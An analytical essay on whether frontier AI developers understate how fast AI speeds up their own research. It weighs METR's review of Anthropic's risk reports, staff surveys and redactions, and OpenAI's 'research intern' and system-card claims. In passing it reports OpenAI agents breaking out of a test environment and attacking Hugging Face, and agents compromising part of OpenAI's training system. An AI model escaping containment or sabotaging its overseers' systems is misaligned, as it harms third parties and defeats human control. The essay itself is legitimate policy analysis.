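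A reviewer can also ask whether a smaller redaction would have protected the secret. Anthropic had a Claude model review one of its risk assessments and published the criticisms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model objected to the complete redaction of one incident, on the grounds that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. That incident concerned the behaviour of AI models, but the question also applies to acceleration, because a developer that can't publish its data can usually still publish the range of its estimate.

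A third approach is to see what happened afterwards. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (Bao, Kim and Su, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes one such study. The researchers used short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall, as a sign that managers privately knew of bad news, because short sellers often know much the same bad news as managers. Companies with more short selling than ordinary factors explained asked to redact more in the next quarter, even when they faced similar competition. Companies that redacted when this unexplained short selling was high later performed worse. Those that redacted when it was low later performed better, as we would expect if they were protecting something valuable.

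This method doesn't transfer well to AI. In the contracts study, bad news and trade secrets led to opposite results, but an AI developer might hide fast research from politicians and would also hide it from competitors. If a heavily redacted report came out shortly before a large improvement in the developer's models, either motive could explain the redactions.

Another clue is whether companies disclose less when oversight weakens. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon found in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* that companies redacted more often after a 2019 reform reduced the SEC's oversight of redactions. Insider trading after redacted filings also increased, which suggests that some of the hidden terms mattered to investors. But the reform also made redacting easier, so even companies with nothing to hide had a reason to redact more.

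To show a political motive, a reviewer needs evidence that the text would have been different if the politics had been different. Evidence would be strong if it showed that a developer had routinely published its upper estimates until a bill appeared, or that its lobbyists had removed a sentence its lawyers had approved.

### Statements to regulators and investors

A developer that understates its figures for political reasons has no reason to understate them to investors who like rapid progress. Researchers could therefore compare what it tells policymakers with what it tells those investors, provided that both statements concern the same quantity, models and date.

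These conditions are easy to miss. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold. The day before, it had published a technical document stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the technical document was about a single model.

A developer's statements to investors aren't a neutral standard either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-offering document as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan while playing down the danger. If a developer gave investors a figure of 2.3 and a regulator 1.9, it might have exaggerated to investors, understated to the regulator, or both, and only its private estimate would show which.

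Comparing what a developer tells the public with what it tells investors is more useful for ruling out understatement than for confirming it. A developer probably believes a low public figure if it gives investors the same one in a document where a material falsehood could cost it billions.

### Changes of method, and their timing

Several unrelated changes of method that all lower a figure are stronger evidence of understatement than a single change, which is weak evidence because the new method may be better. Zhang and Zhang (2018), in *Political Corruption and Accounting Choices*, found this kind of pattern among American firms with headquarters in more corrupt states. These firms reported lower earnings than others, were more likely to depreciate their assets quickly, and had larger reserves that reduced the recorded value of their equipment and stock.

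If honest changes of method were independent and equally likely to raise or lower an acceleration figure, five changes would all lower it only one time in 32. But such changes are seldom independent. A team that decides to trust its staff surveys less may change the questions, the sample and the average it reports for that same reason. To tell whether a change lowered the figure, researchers would also need the results under both the old and new methods, which usually only the developer can calculate.

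Anthropic's changes to its threshold, as distinct from its measurements, have not all pointed in one direction.

Timing is more informative when the company doesn't choose the date. Yoo (2019), in *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?*, used the expiry dates of union contracts, which companies can't move to suit their other news. Companies redacted more when wage talks were imminent, particularly if the union couldn't accurately predict the company's performance. Commercial secrecy doesn't readily explain this, since competitors pose no greater threat just before wage talks.

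For AI developers, the equivalent dates are hearings, votes and the days when laws take effect. The test needs a series of private estimates as well as the published ones, because research is speeding up over the same months and the published figure could keep rising while the developer understated the acceleration more and more. Researchers would look for a gap between the private and published estimates that widened before a vote and closed after it. They should expect the widest gap in quantities that outsiders can't measure, because an understatement there is less likely to be discovered.

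### Forecasts and later revisions

Outsiders can also forecast a developer's acceleration and compare the forecast with its report. Suppose benchmark scores suggest that a developer's models gained 60-fold in the past year, compared with the ninefold gain of an ordinary year in Anthropic's worked example. The acceleration is

ln 60 / ln 9 ≈ 1.86

Now suppose its computing power grew fourfold instead of the usual threefold, and it had twice as many researchers as its old hiring trend would have produced. If the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, the extra researchers alone would make algorithms improve 1.41 times as fast. Without any help from AI, the expected acceleration would be

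½ × (ln 4 / ln 3) + ½ × √2 ≈ 0.63 + 0.71 = 1.34

AI would then have to account for most of the remaining 0.52. A developer that reported an overall acceleration of 1.2 would need to justify that figure.

But the result depends on how well benchmark scores translate into gains. A true gain of 30-fold would imply an acceleration of 1.55, and a gain of 120-fold would imply 2.18. The forecast might show that a report of 1.2 was too low, but it could not distinguish 1.8 from 2.1, a difference that matters when the threshold is 2.

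The data are patchy too. Chan and colleagues want companies and outside organisations to start tracking spending and researchers' time, which would supply some of the inputs. For results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of largely software tasks that AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Their measurements cover public models, so a forecast based on them will be too low for a developer that keeps its best model private. A mismatch also shows only that the reported figure was wrong, and the developer may have believed it.

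Later revisions have the same weakness. A developer might raise its August figure in December because a bill had failed, because better evidence had arrived, or because it had found a mistake. Anthropic told investors that it had been late to notice past speed-ups, which supports the last explanation. A company that had deliberately understated its figures would also have reason to say it hadn't noticed, though a false statement like that in a share offering would be legally risky.

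Researchers need a dated record of what the developer believed at the time. If its staff's best estimate in August was 1.7 and it published 1.7, any shortfall from the true figure was an honest mistake, however large. If it published 1.7 when their estimate was 2.1, error is a poor explanation, which leaves understatement, caution and secrecy.

### Internal documents and testimony

Internal documents are the best evidence of what a developer believed and the only common source of direct evidence about why it published something else. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, the company also supplied its own internal review of the report, its staff survey questions and details of how it followed up with participants. A reviewer can use such material to check how the company reached its figure, but establishing a motive would require successive drafts and the messages about them. Voluntary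 reviewers generally have to ask the company for these, though courts and legislative committees can demand them.

Investigators should not treat an internal argument as a scandal. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed about whether to raise the level of risk in one assessment. The company did raise it, and a healthy review should include this kind of disagreement. The reasons people gave matter more than the fact that they argued. Objecting to a figure of 2.1 because the survey sample is too small to support it is caution, whereas objecting because the figure will be read out at the hearing is political.

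The absence of such a message is weak evidence, because sensible managers don't put these instructions in writing. Testimony can provide the missing evidence, particularly if it comes from several people who had no chance to coordinate their accounts. But a witness may have a grievance or still resent losing the original argument.

### How much should one finding change our minds?

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is shading its figures. A reviewer then finds that the private version of a report contains a higher estimate than the public one. The observer judges that this finding had a probability of 0.6 if the developer was shading and 0.2 if it wasn't. All these numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule,

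probability of shading = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

The finding nearly doubles the observer's suspicion, yet leaves a 44% chance of an innocent explanation.

The result depends heavily on the 0.2, which is an average over the four rival explanations. The next table breaks the average down by explanation. In the last two columns, the observer raises the probability that a cautious developer would produce the same finding from 0.2 to 0.5.

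| Explanation | Before the finding | Probability of the finding | After the finding | Revised probability of the finding | Revised result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shading | 30% | 0.6 | 56% | 0.6 | 44% |
| Caution | 30% | 0.2 | 19% | 0.5 | 37% |
| Secrecy | 20% | 0.3 | 19% | 0.3 | 15% |
| Error | 10% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Truly low value | 10% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.1 | 2% |

Understatement now has a probability below 50%, and caution is almost as likely. If the finding had a probability of 0.5 under all four rival explanations, the chance of understatement would rise only from 30% to 34%. Two people who agree on every fact about a report can therefore reach different conclusions because they disagree about how a cautious scientist would write.

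A second independent finding as strong as the first would raise the chance of shading from 56% to 79%. But several articles about one METR review are not independent, and counting each separately would make the case look much stronger than it is. If the reviewer instead compares the two versions and finds no gap, the chance of shading falls from 30% to about 18%.

### Few developers and few reports

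Statistical tests will be weak for years because there are so few developers and reports. If Anthropic's private estimate exceeded its published figure in five reports in a row, random error alone would produce that pattern only 1 time in 32. But five reports, at one every three to six months, would take one to two years, and the company might well change its threshold again in that time. The result would also count only against random error, because a consistently cautious team would produce the same pattern.

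Comparing companies could provide weak evidence of understatement. If companies understate acceleration because they fear crossing a threshold, Anthropic should do so most when its true figure is just above 2. OpenAI has less reason to understate at that level because its test is fivefold acceleration. But with only two companies, a difference in scientific habits could easily produce the same contrast.

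Researchers who run this many tests can also find suspicious patterns by chance. If seven independent tests each give a false alarm 5% of the time, about 30% of honest companies will trigger at least one. The usual protection is to write down the test before seeing the data, which several of these tests allow. Outsiders could publish a forecast and its margin of error before a developer's next report. The dates of many votes and hearings are public, so researchers could name in advance the weeks when they expect a gap to widen. A reviewer could decide which statements to compare, and which differences would count, before opening the private version.

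Researchers can't control when a leak or a whistleblower will appear, but they can state beforehand what kinds of documents would persuade them that the motive was political or that it wasn't.

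## What did outside reviewers find in Anthropic's reports of its acceleration?

METR has already run some of these tests at Anthropic. In 2026 it reviewed the company's February and August risk reports with access to private material, and its staff then spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its findings don't establish that anyone lowered a figure for political reasons, and some are evidence against it.

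### The February survey

By February, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was less capable than an entry-level researcher. Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that the model had reached or nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one internal test suite. It scored 0.613 on another suite, where Anthropic needed a score below 0.6 to rule out entry-level ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

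The main question was whether Opus 4.6, given better software around it, had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met this threshold. Staff thought it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked enough knowledge of the company to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a twofold uplift.

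According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted the response as a no, telling METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it would have been accurate to say that one person hadn't answered and the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

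Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk, so it could catch misunderstandings that overstated the risk but not ones that understated it. If two of the other eleven had imagined a threshold that was too hard, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think the follow-up conversations put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them.

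The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have picked that answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. That would be poor support for a rating of "very low" risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

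The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards answering no. Its title referred to ASL-4, a tier of safeguards in Anthropic's earlier policy, and the introduction told staff that their answers would help the company rule that tier in or out. The table with the key question covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both the framing and the small sample minor faults.

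It objected more strongly to Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low because the model couldn't fully automate research. AI systems that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up progress enormously while people still chose the direction. A survey about replacing a whole researcher would not detect this speed-up.

METR finished two versions of its review in April. The first covered the report as it stood, and the second assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and describe the software improvements as "modest", the word used in the survey. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the original report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field after months of use.

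Nearly all the faults METR found would have made the model look less capable or less dangerous. Most of them came from a single questionnaire, though, so the pattern is weaker evidence of deliberate understating than it looks. People who expect to rule something out tend to write questions that help them do so, even if they never think about regulators. Anthropic also had little to gain from concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold, since it had already published a sabotage report that covered much of what crossing it would have required. It gave METR the questionnaire and the account of its follow-ups, without which METR could not have made most of these criticisms. It also published the score of 0.613, which made the model look more capable. Apart from the miscount, METR found Anthropic's summaries of the survey and of its monitoring generally consistent with what METR had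 seen in private.

Anthropic may have made a more important mistake about the pace of progress. In February its best estimate, held with low confidence, was that exponential progress had been "relatively steady" over the past year or so. METR's later analysis found much faster progress from October 2025 onwards. But a company that has advanced at double speed for four months is only four months ahead of its old trend, and one unusually good model could produce the same lead. Such a mistake is easy to explain without a motive to understate progress, and it fits Anthropic's later admission to investors that it had been slow to notice large increases in its research speed.

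### Two versions of the August report

According to Axios, Anthropic told the public in its August report that it was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research, but that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's work.

The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was also just below 2, and according to Brinsa, the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

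Anthropic's best estimate really was below 2, and the company suspected that even this was too high, so its public statement was not an understatement in the strict sense. But the statement left out the chance that the true figure was 2 or more. If Anthropic privately put that chance at, say, 35%, "not yet by a factor of 2" would be more likely true than false, but a legislator would plan differently for a one-in-three chance than for no chance. Anthropic did give readers some warning by saying it was less confident than before.

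METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the acceleration threshold of 2, which was close to Anthropic's private view. But the public read a firmer statement than either had made in private.

Commercial secrecy is a weak explanation for the omission, since the missing words reveal no method. A more ordinary explanation is that the policy requires a yes-or-no decision, and an editor may have reported the decision without the doubts. The political explanation is that the words "plausible we do exceed" were left out because journalists and legislators would have seized on them. Either of these last two could account for the omission.

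Anthropic also published evidence that made its progress look faster. Its report covered Model 2, the internal model it didn't plan to release. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A company that wanted its research to look slow could have published only the index. Oddly, the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the researcher test, higher than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't give it a full set of general skills.

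Mowshowitz was sceptical of these risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed a lot of information it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His judgement assumes that the company didn't leave out the worst of it without saying so. The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside audit of the report but hadn't done so.

METR's staff nevertheless began work at the company on August 12, the same week Axios covered the report. If Anthropic's managers had knowingly misled the public about acceleration, they took a considerable risk by showing evaluators the private version. They kept the right to redact what METR published, but they couldn't stop METR from disclosing that they had redacted something.

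### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside study of acceleration at any AI developer so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic until October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Mowshowitz quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. That access included Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

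The main public measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution, and allowing for its longer upper side, gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. Anthropic could have repeated its August sentence in October based on the index alone. Most of METR's staff judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast, drawing on other evidence as well as the index.

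Different methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first would be a measurement problem, which doesn't by itself imply that anyone had a motive. A developer looking for a low number could have cited METR's 1.4 and argued that it was well below the threshold.

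METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the speed-up when it began in late 2025. It put AI's share at roughly 80% by October. Applying that share to the index estimate would put AI's contribution at 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, although Anthropic's threshold applies to the whole speed-up, including the part not due to AI.

Staff at Anthropic had also been giving higher estimates of their own uplift, as the table shows.

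| 2026 | Who answered | Typical uplift |
|---|---|---|
| February | 16 technical staff | 2 (median) |
| March | 130 people in research teams | About 4 (median) |
| October | Staff voting in informal emoji polls | About 12 (average) |

The samples and models differed each time, so these figures don't form a reliable trend. The February figure may be low partly because Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles. Its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of AI, so the February sample was probably better.

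Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of METR's case. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Cotra notes that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up, and Mowshowitz notes that it also includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published index does.

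If so, the redactions made the acceleration look less well established than METR believed it was, which would suit a developer with political worries. But Anthropic left in the conclusion, which was the politically dangerous part. That same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported to a general audience that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A developer afraid of legislators would most want to remove that conclusion. Anthropic's redactions look much more like those of a developer afraid of competitors, which would remove the data behind it.

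### Had Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

In early November Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold, but on November 6 Cotra concluded that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, so the conclusion was based on the public text.

METR's estimates of the pace of progress and of AI's share in it support that reading. Further acceleration must also be likely, and METR's findings support this too. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it.

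The doubling is the least certain part, because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest extended pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was 10% faster than METR's average, a twofold acceleration on METR's baseline falls to 1.8 on Anthropic's. But AI was already helping with some research in 2025, which may have raised METR's average. If the right baseline is 10% slower than that average, the figure rises to 2.2.

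Anthropic didn't have to settle this when it declared a crossing on November 10, because the words "or expect" in its policy let it base the declaration on future models. It could declare a crossing without saying that any existing model had reached the threshold or withdrawing what it had said in August.

The same wording makes the August decision harder to defend. The policy already allowed for expected progress when Anthropic prepared that report, and the company's central estimate was just below 2. If its managers also expected the pace to pass 2 within a few months, they arguably should have declared a crossing then. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes only the pace they had already reached. So Anthropic's forecast at the time matters more for judging the August decision than whether the indicator that METR calculated at 1.97 had reached 2.

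Anthropic made its declaration five days after METR published, but the timing doesn't establish that outside scrutiny forced it. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, so it presumably read a draft before November 5, and perhaps before it wrote "may imminently meet". It also had its own data on the same research. METR may have changed the company's mind, or Anthropic may have been about to declare a crossing anyway.

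### Caution, secrecy, error or politics?

Honest error deserves more weight as an explanation than it might seem to, because people with no stake in Anthropic's duties also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When Anthropic published a survey in which its staff reported a fourfold uplift, Redwood Research thought that figure very unlikely to be right and guessed about 1.55. It estimated that a true fourfold uplift would have made AI progress 1.75 times as fast, already close to the threshold. Anthropic's survey therefore implied more acceleration than many independent researchers believed.

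The survey is also hard to reconcile with a plan to understate acceleration. Anthropic volunteered the fourfold figure and the eightfold rise in merged code. It added caveats, but if it had been worried about the numbers, it could have left them out.

Scientific caution may explain some of the figures that Anthropic published in the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in late September, in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, that the speed-up was "at least" 1.5. Its private central estimate in August had been just below 2. If the two figures measured the same thing, Anthropic published only a lower bound, as careful scientists often do. The later gap between Anthropic's figure of 1.7 and METR's figure of 1.9, which included recent internal models, is probably due more to secrecy about unreleased models than to caution.

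The best evidence for a political motive is still the August report, in which Anthropic told METR that its acceleration had plausibly passed 2 but did not tell the public. The best evidence against one is that Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access and showed them the private report, when it could have refused to do either. Both accounts became public because of Anthropic's own decision.

But by the time METR published, Amodei had asked for limits on the pace of AI progress and Anthropic was selling shares. A credible outside finding that its research had doubled in speed would help both the case for limits and the share sale. Allowing METR to publish is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to hide its acceleration in November, but weaker evidence about what it wanted in February or early August.

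Anthropic's statements did become bolder as these incentives grew, from "relatively steady" in February to a declared crossing in November. But research was also speeding up over those months, so an honest company's statements would have changed in much the same way. On the public evidence, caution, secrecy and slowness to notice a change explain most of what Anthropic reported, even if no one there was worried about legislators. The August omission is the only item that politics explains about as well.

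Earlier drafts of that sentence, and the forecasts available to Anthropic's managers when they approved it, would do more to settle the matter than another estimate of the speed-up. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the company for the full METR report and whatever else it knows.

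## What do developers' public claims about internal AI use suggest?

No outsider has studied another developer's research as closely as METR studied Anthropic's. For OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, readers rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. Some say a lot about how much work AI does for their staff, and most also judge whether their models have crossed a research threshold. The statements about staff work can sound as if AI already does most AI research, while the threshold judgments can sound as if little has changed. The two rarely contradict each other, because they are based on different measures. Two statements that OpenAI made in September 2026 come closest to a conflict.

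### What the companies have claimed

| Developer | Date | Claim | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2025 | An AI system made its own training more efficient | Research announcement |
| Meta | July 2025 | "Glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves | Open letter from the chief executive |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Most staff can fully delegate 0–20% of their work | Published staff survey |
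| Google | Early 2026 | AI writes about half of new code | Remarks to investors |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | A new coding model helped build itself | Product launch |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | Claude writes 70–90% of the code for future models | Magazine article |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Claude writes more than 80% of merged code | Policy paper |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | AI does 26% of research work with only high-level supervision | Cited in a GovAI paper |
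| OpenAI | September 2026 | AI can do research tasks that take a skilled person a few days | Company blog |

None of these claims is an estimate of how much faster the company's research is going, and several are hard to interpret. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* lists OpenAI's launch claim that its model "helped build itself" beside a claim Google DeepMind made the year before. OpenAI's phrase could mean that the model wrote half the training code or that it fixed a few bugs. DeepMind's claim, that its system cut Gemini's training time by about 1%, was more precise and much smaller.

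Google's figure for AI-written code covers the whole company, including programmers who work on maps and email, so it is weak evidence about AI research. Even Anthropic's figure is imprecise. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* covered the same June paper but gave different figures in their headlines.

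Anthropic set a stricter standard for the earlier of its two delegation figures, although the figures look similar. In the 2025 survey, it contrasted ordinary use of Claude, which people supervise and check, with handing over tasks that need no checking. Work done under high-level supervision may still get checked at the end. Staff also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Such work adds to AI's share without necessarily speeding up the main research.

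### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, 2026, it announced in a blog post, *Research acceleration*, that it had met the goal. OpenAI defines such an intern as a human-directed AI system that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher days.

The post also reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for one AI agent, so a researcher who keeps four agents running for eight hours uses four agent-workdays. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research *output* for each human day. But OpenAI had counted running time, and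 an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful.

The acceleration implied by the figure depends on how much an hour of an agent's time is worth relative to an hour of a researcher's. Suppose it is worth a fifth as much. Total research labour is then 1 + 3.1 × 0.2, or 1.62 times what the humans supply alone. If the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumed for Anthropic, and better algorithms normally account for half of all progress, overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast. It is 1.5 times as fast if an agent's hour is worth as much as a researcher's, and 2.1 times as fast if it is worth three times as much. OpenAI hasn't published a value, so the figure is consistent with almost any estimate of acceleration a reader already held.

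OpenAI was fairly candid that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output. Use was also very uneven. The median researcher spent a little over $600 a day on agents, while the top tenth spent more than $7,000.

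Three days earlier, OpenAI had reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its new model did not reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level when it helps as much as a mid-career research engineer would.

An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so the two statements are consistent as written. The post also described a system of agents and tools, whereas the card assessed one model. Still, a system that can finish several days of a skilled researcher's work is more capable than an ordinary intern, and the research organisation was running three agents for every person.

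OpenAI's evidence for the lower judgement is also rather indirect. The card lists five sets of tests: debugging, writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips, training a small language model, improving an existing model, and machine learning competitions. Debugging is the only one where OpenAI compared Astra's score with a pass mark for High. That test used 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra scored 32 out of 41, or 78.05%. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. If the pass mark were 80%, Astra would have needed only one more bug to pass.

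The threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers, and the figures in the September 6 post are more direct evidence of that than a debugging test. OpenAI was collecting those figures by mid-August, but the system card's assessment of self-improvement relies on the tests. A reader who suspects understatement could point to this choice. A simpler explanation is that a system card covers a new model, and a company can't have months of usage data on a model it has just built.

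OpenAI also had little to gain from avoiding the High level. A High rating mainly leads to stronger security, and Astra was already under the strictest controls the company had ever used because OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cyberattacks in the same card.

### A crossing that OpenAI did report

OpenAI's cyber rating is some of the best evidence against the idea that developers avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. This was the first model it had put in that category. A developer trying to avoid such a declaration could have spent another month testing.

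But the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models were hard to hide. A few weeks earlier, a group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders can also test a released model's hacking skills, but not how much it speeds up OpenAI's research. OpenAI's honesty about hacking is therefore only weak evidence that it is honest about research acceleration.

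The crossing also disrupted OpenAI's work less than one might expect. In the week after it restricted Astra on August 7, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. From these figures, Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. If declaring a research threshold crossed would cause equally little disruption, OpenAI has little reason to avoid it, at least until a law makes doing so more burdensome.

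### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels in several areas, including AI research. The company applied the framework to an earlier model in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and to its newest model in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). AI could write half of Google's code, or nearly all of it, without a model reaching the framework's levels for accelerating or automating research, so a finding that a model hadn't reached them wouldn't conflict with anything Google has told investors about code.

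But such a verdict doesn't show whether a model fell just short or far short. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined safety documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and argues that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measurement to a safety claim and then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader gets the company's judgement and only part of the evidence for it. For research acceleration, companies usually leave out their estimate of the acceleration.

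Meta and xAI give outsiders less to compare. In his July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the AI self-improvement he had seen slow but undeniable, without giving a figure. Meta later gave METR private information for its spring 2026 risk report. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and weapons such as biological and chemical ones, but not in AI research. A developer without a threshold for AI research can't be found to be just below it, but it also never has to disclose how fast its research is going.

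This leaves a large gap in public knowledge. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented a report as a rare look at how companies that warn about self-improving AI are working to build it. At the end of November, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* was still explaining what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. OpenAI's post is unusually detailed, but the company published no estimate of its overall acceleration and says it will balance future openness against protecting proprietary information.

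### Do loud claims refute the hypothesis?

Unlike oil companies that feared Congress and didn't boast about their profits, AI developers advertise their acceleration. An Anthropic researcher told TIME that recursive self-improvement, in the broadest sense, was already "a present phenomenon", and OpenAI has set a public date for a fully automated researcher. When METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, Mowshowitz thought the result was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. These public claims don't fit well with the idea that the companies are trying to look slow.

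This argument works well against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which developers want everyone to believe that AI barely helps them. It works less well against the version in which a developer understates only the figures that have consequences. Neither the share of code that AI writes nor the number of agents per researcher triggers a duty anywhere, so a developer can publish both freely and still understate the figure that is compared with a threshold. The public record does show high figures for AI activity alongside low assessments against thresholds, but an honest company would produce the same pattern.

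Developers also speak to different audiences. Saying in a launch announcement that a model helped build itself helps to sell the model, and few legislators read launch announcements. But a difference in audience doesn't explain OpenAI's September statements, which appeared three days apart on the company's own websites. OpenAI said it published the more dramatic one to inform democratic debate.

Alarming claims can also be good marketing. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, joked that September 6 was "RSI day" (for recursive self-improvement) at OpenAI, and suspected that the phrase had replaced "AGI" as the company's name for its grand ambition. OpenAI's post documented its researchers' growing use of Codex, a product the company sells. A company that warns that its AI may soon be too powerful to control is also telling investors that the AI is very powerful. But marketing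 is a poor explanation for the less flattering parts of the post, in which OpenAI admitted that it didn't know how to reach full self-improvement safely and described shutting down part of its own training system after agents had compromised it.

Because these claims are common whether or not a developer fears regulation, they shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer shades its threshold figures, and expects loud claims about internal AI use from 75% of developers that do and 90% of those that don't. These numbers are invented. After hearing such claims, the observer should lower the 30% to

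(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 26%

### Developers who ask for regulation

Some developers go further and ask for the rules that, under the hypothesis, they should fear. OpenAI wrote in September that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. It had already raised the question of slowing the whole field in *AI progress and recommendations*. On the same day as the September post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*. According to Kahn, Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written for themselves to become mandatory.

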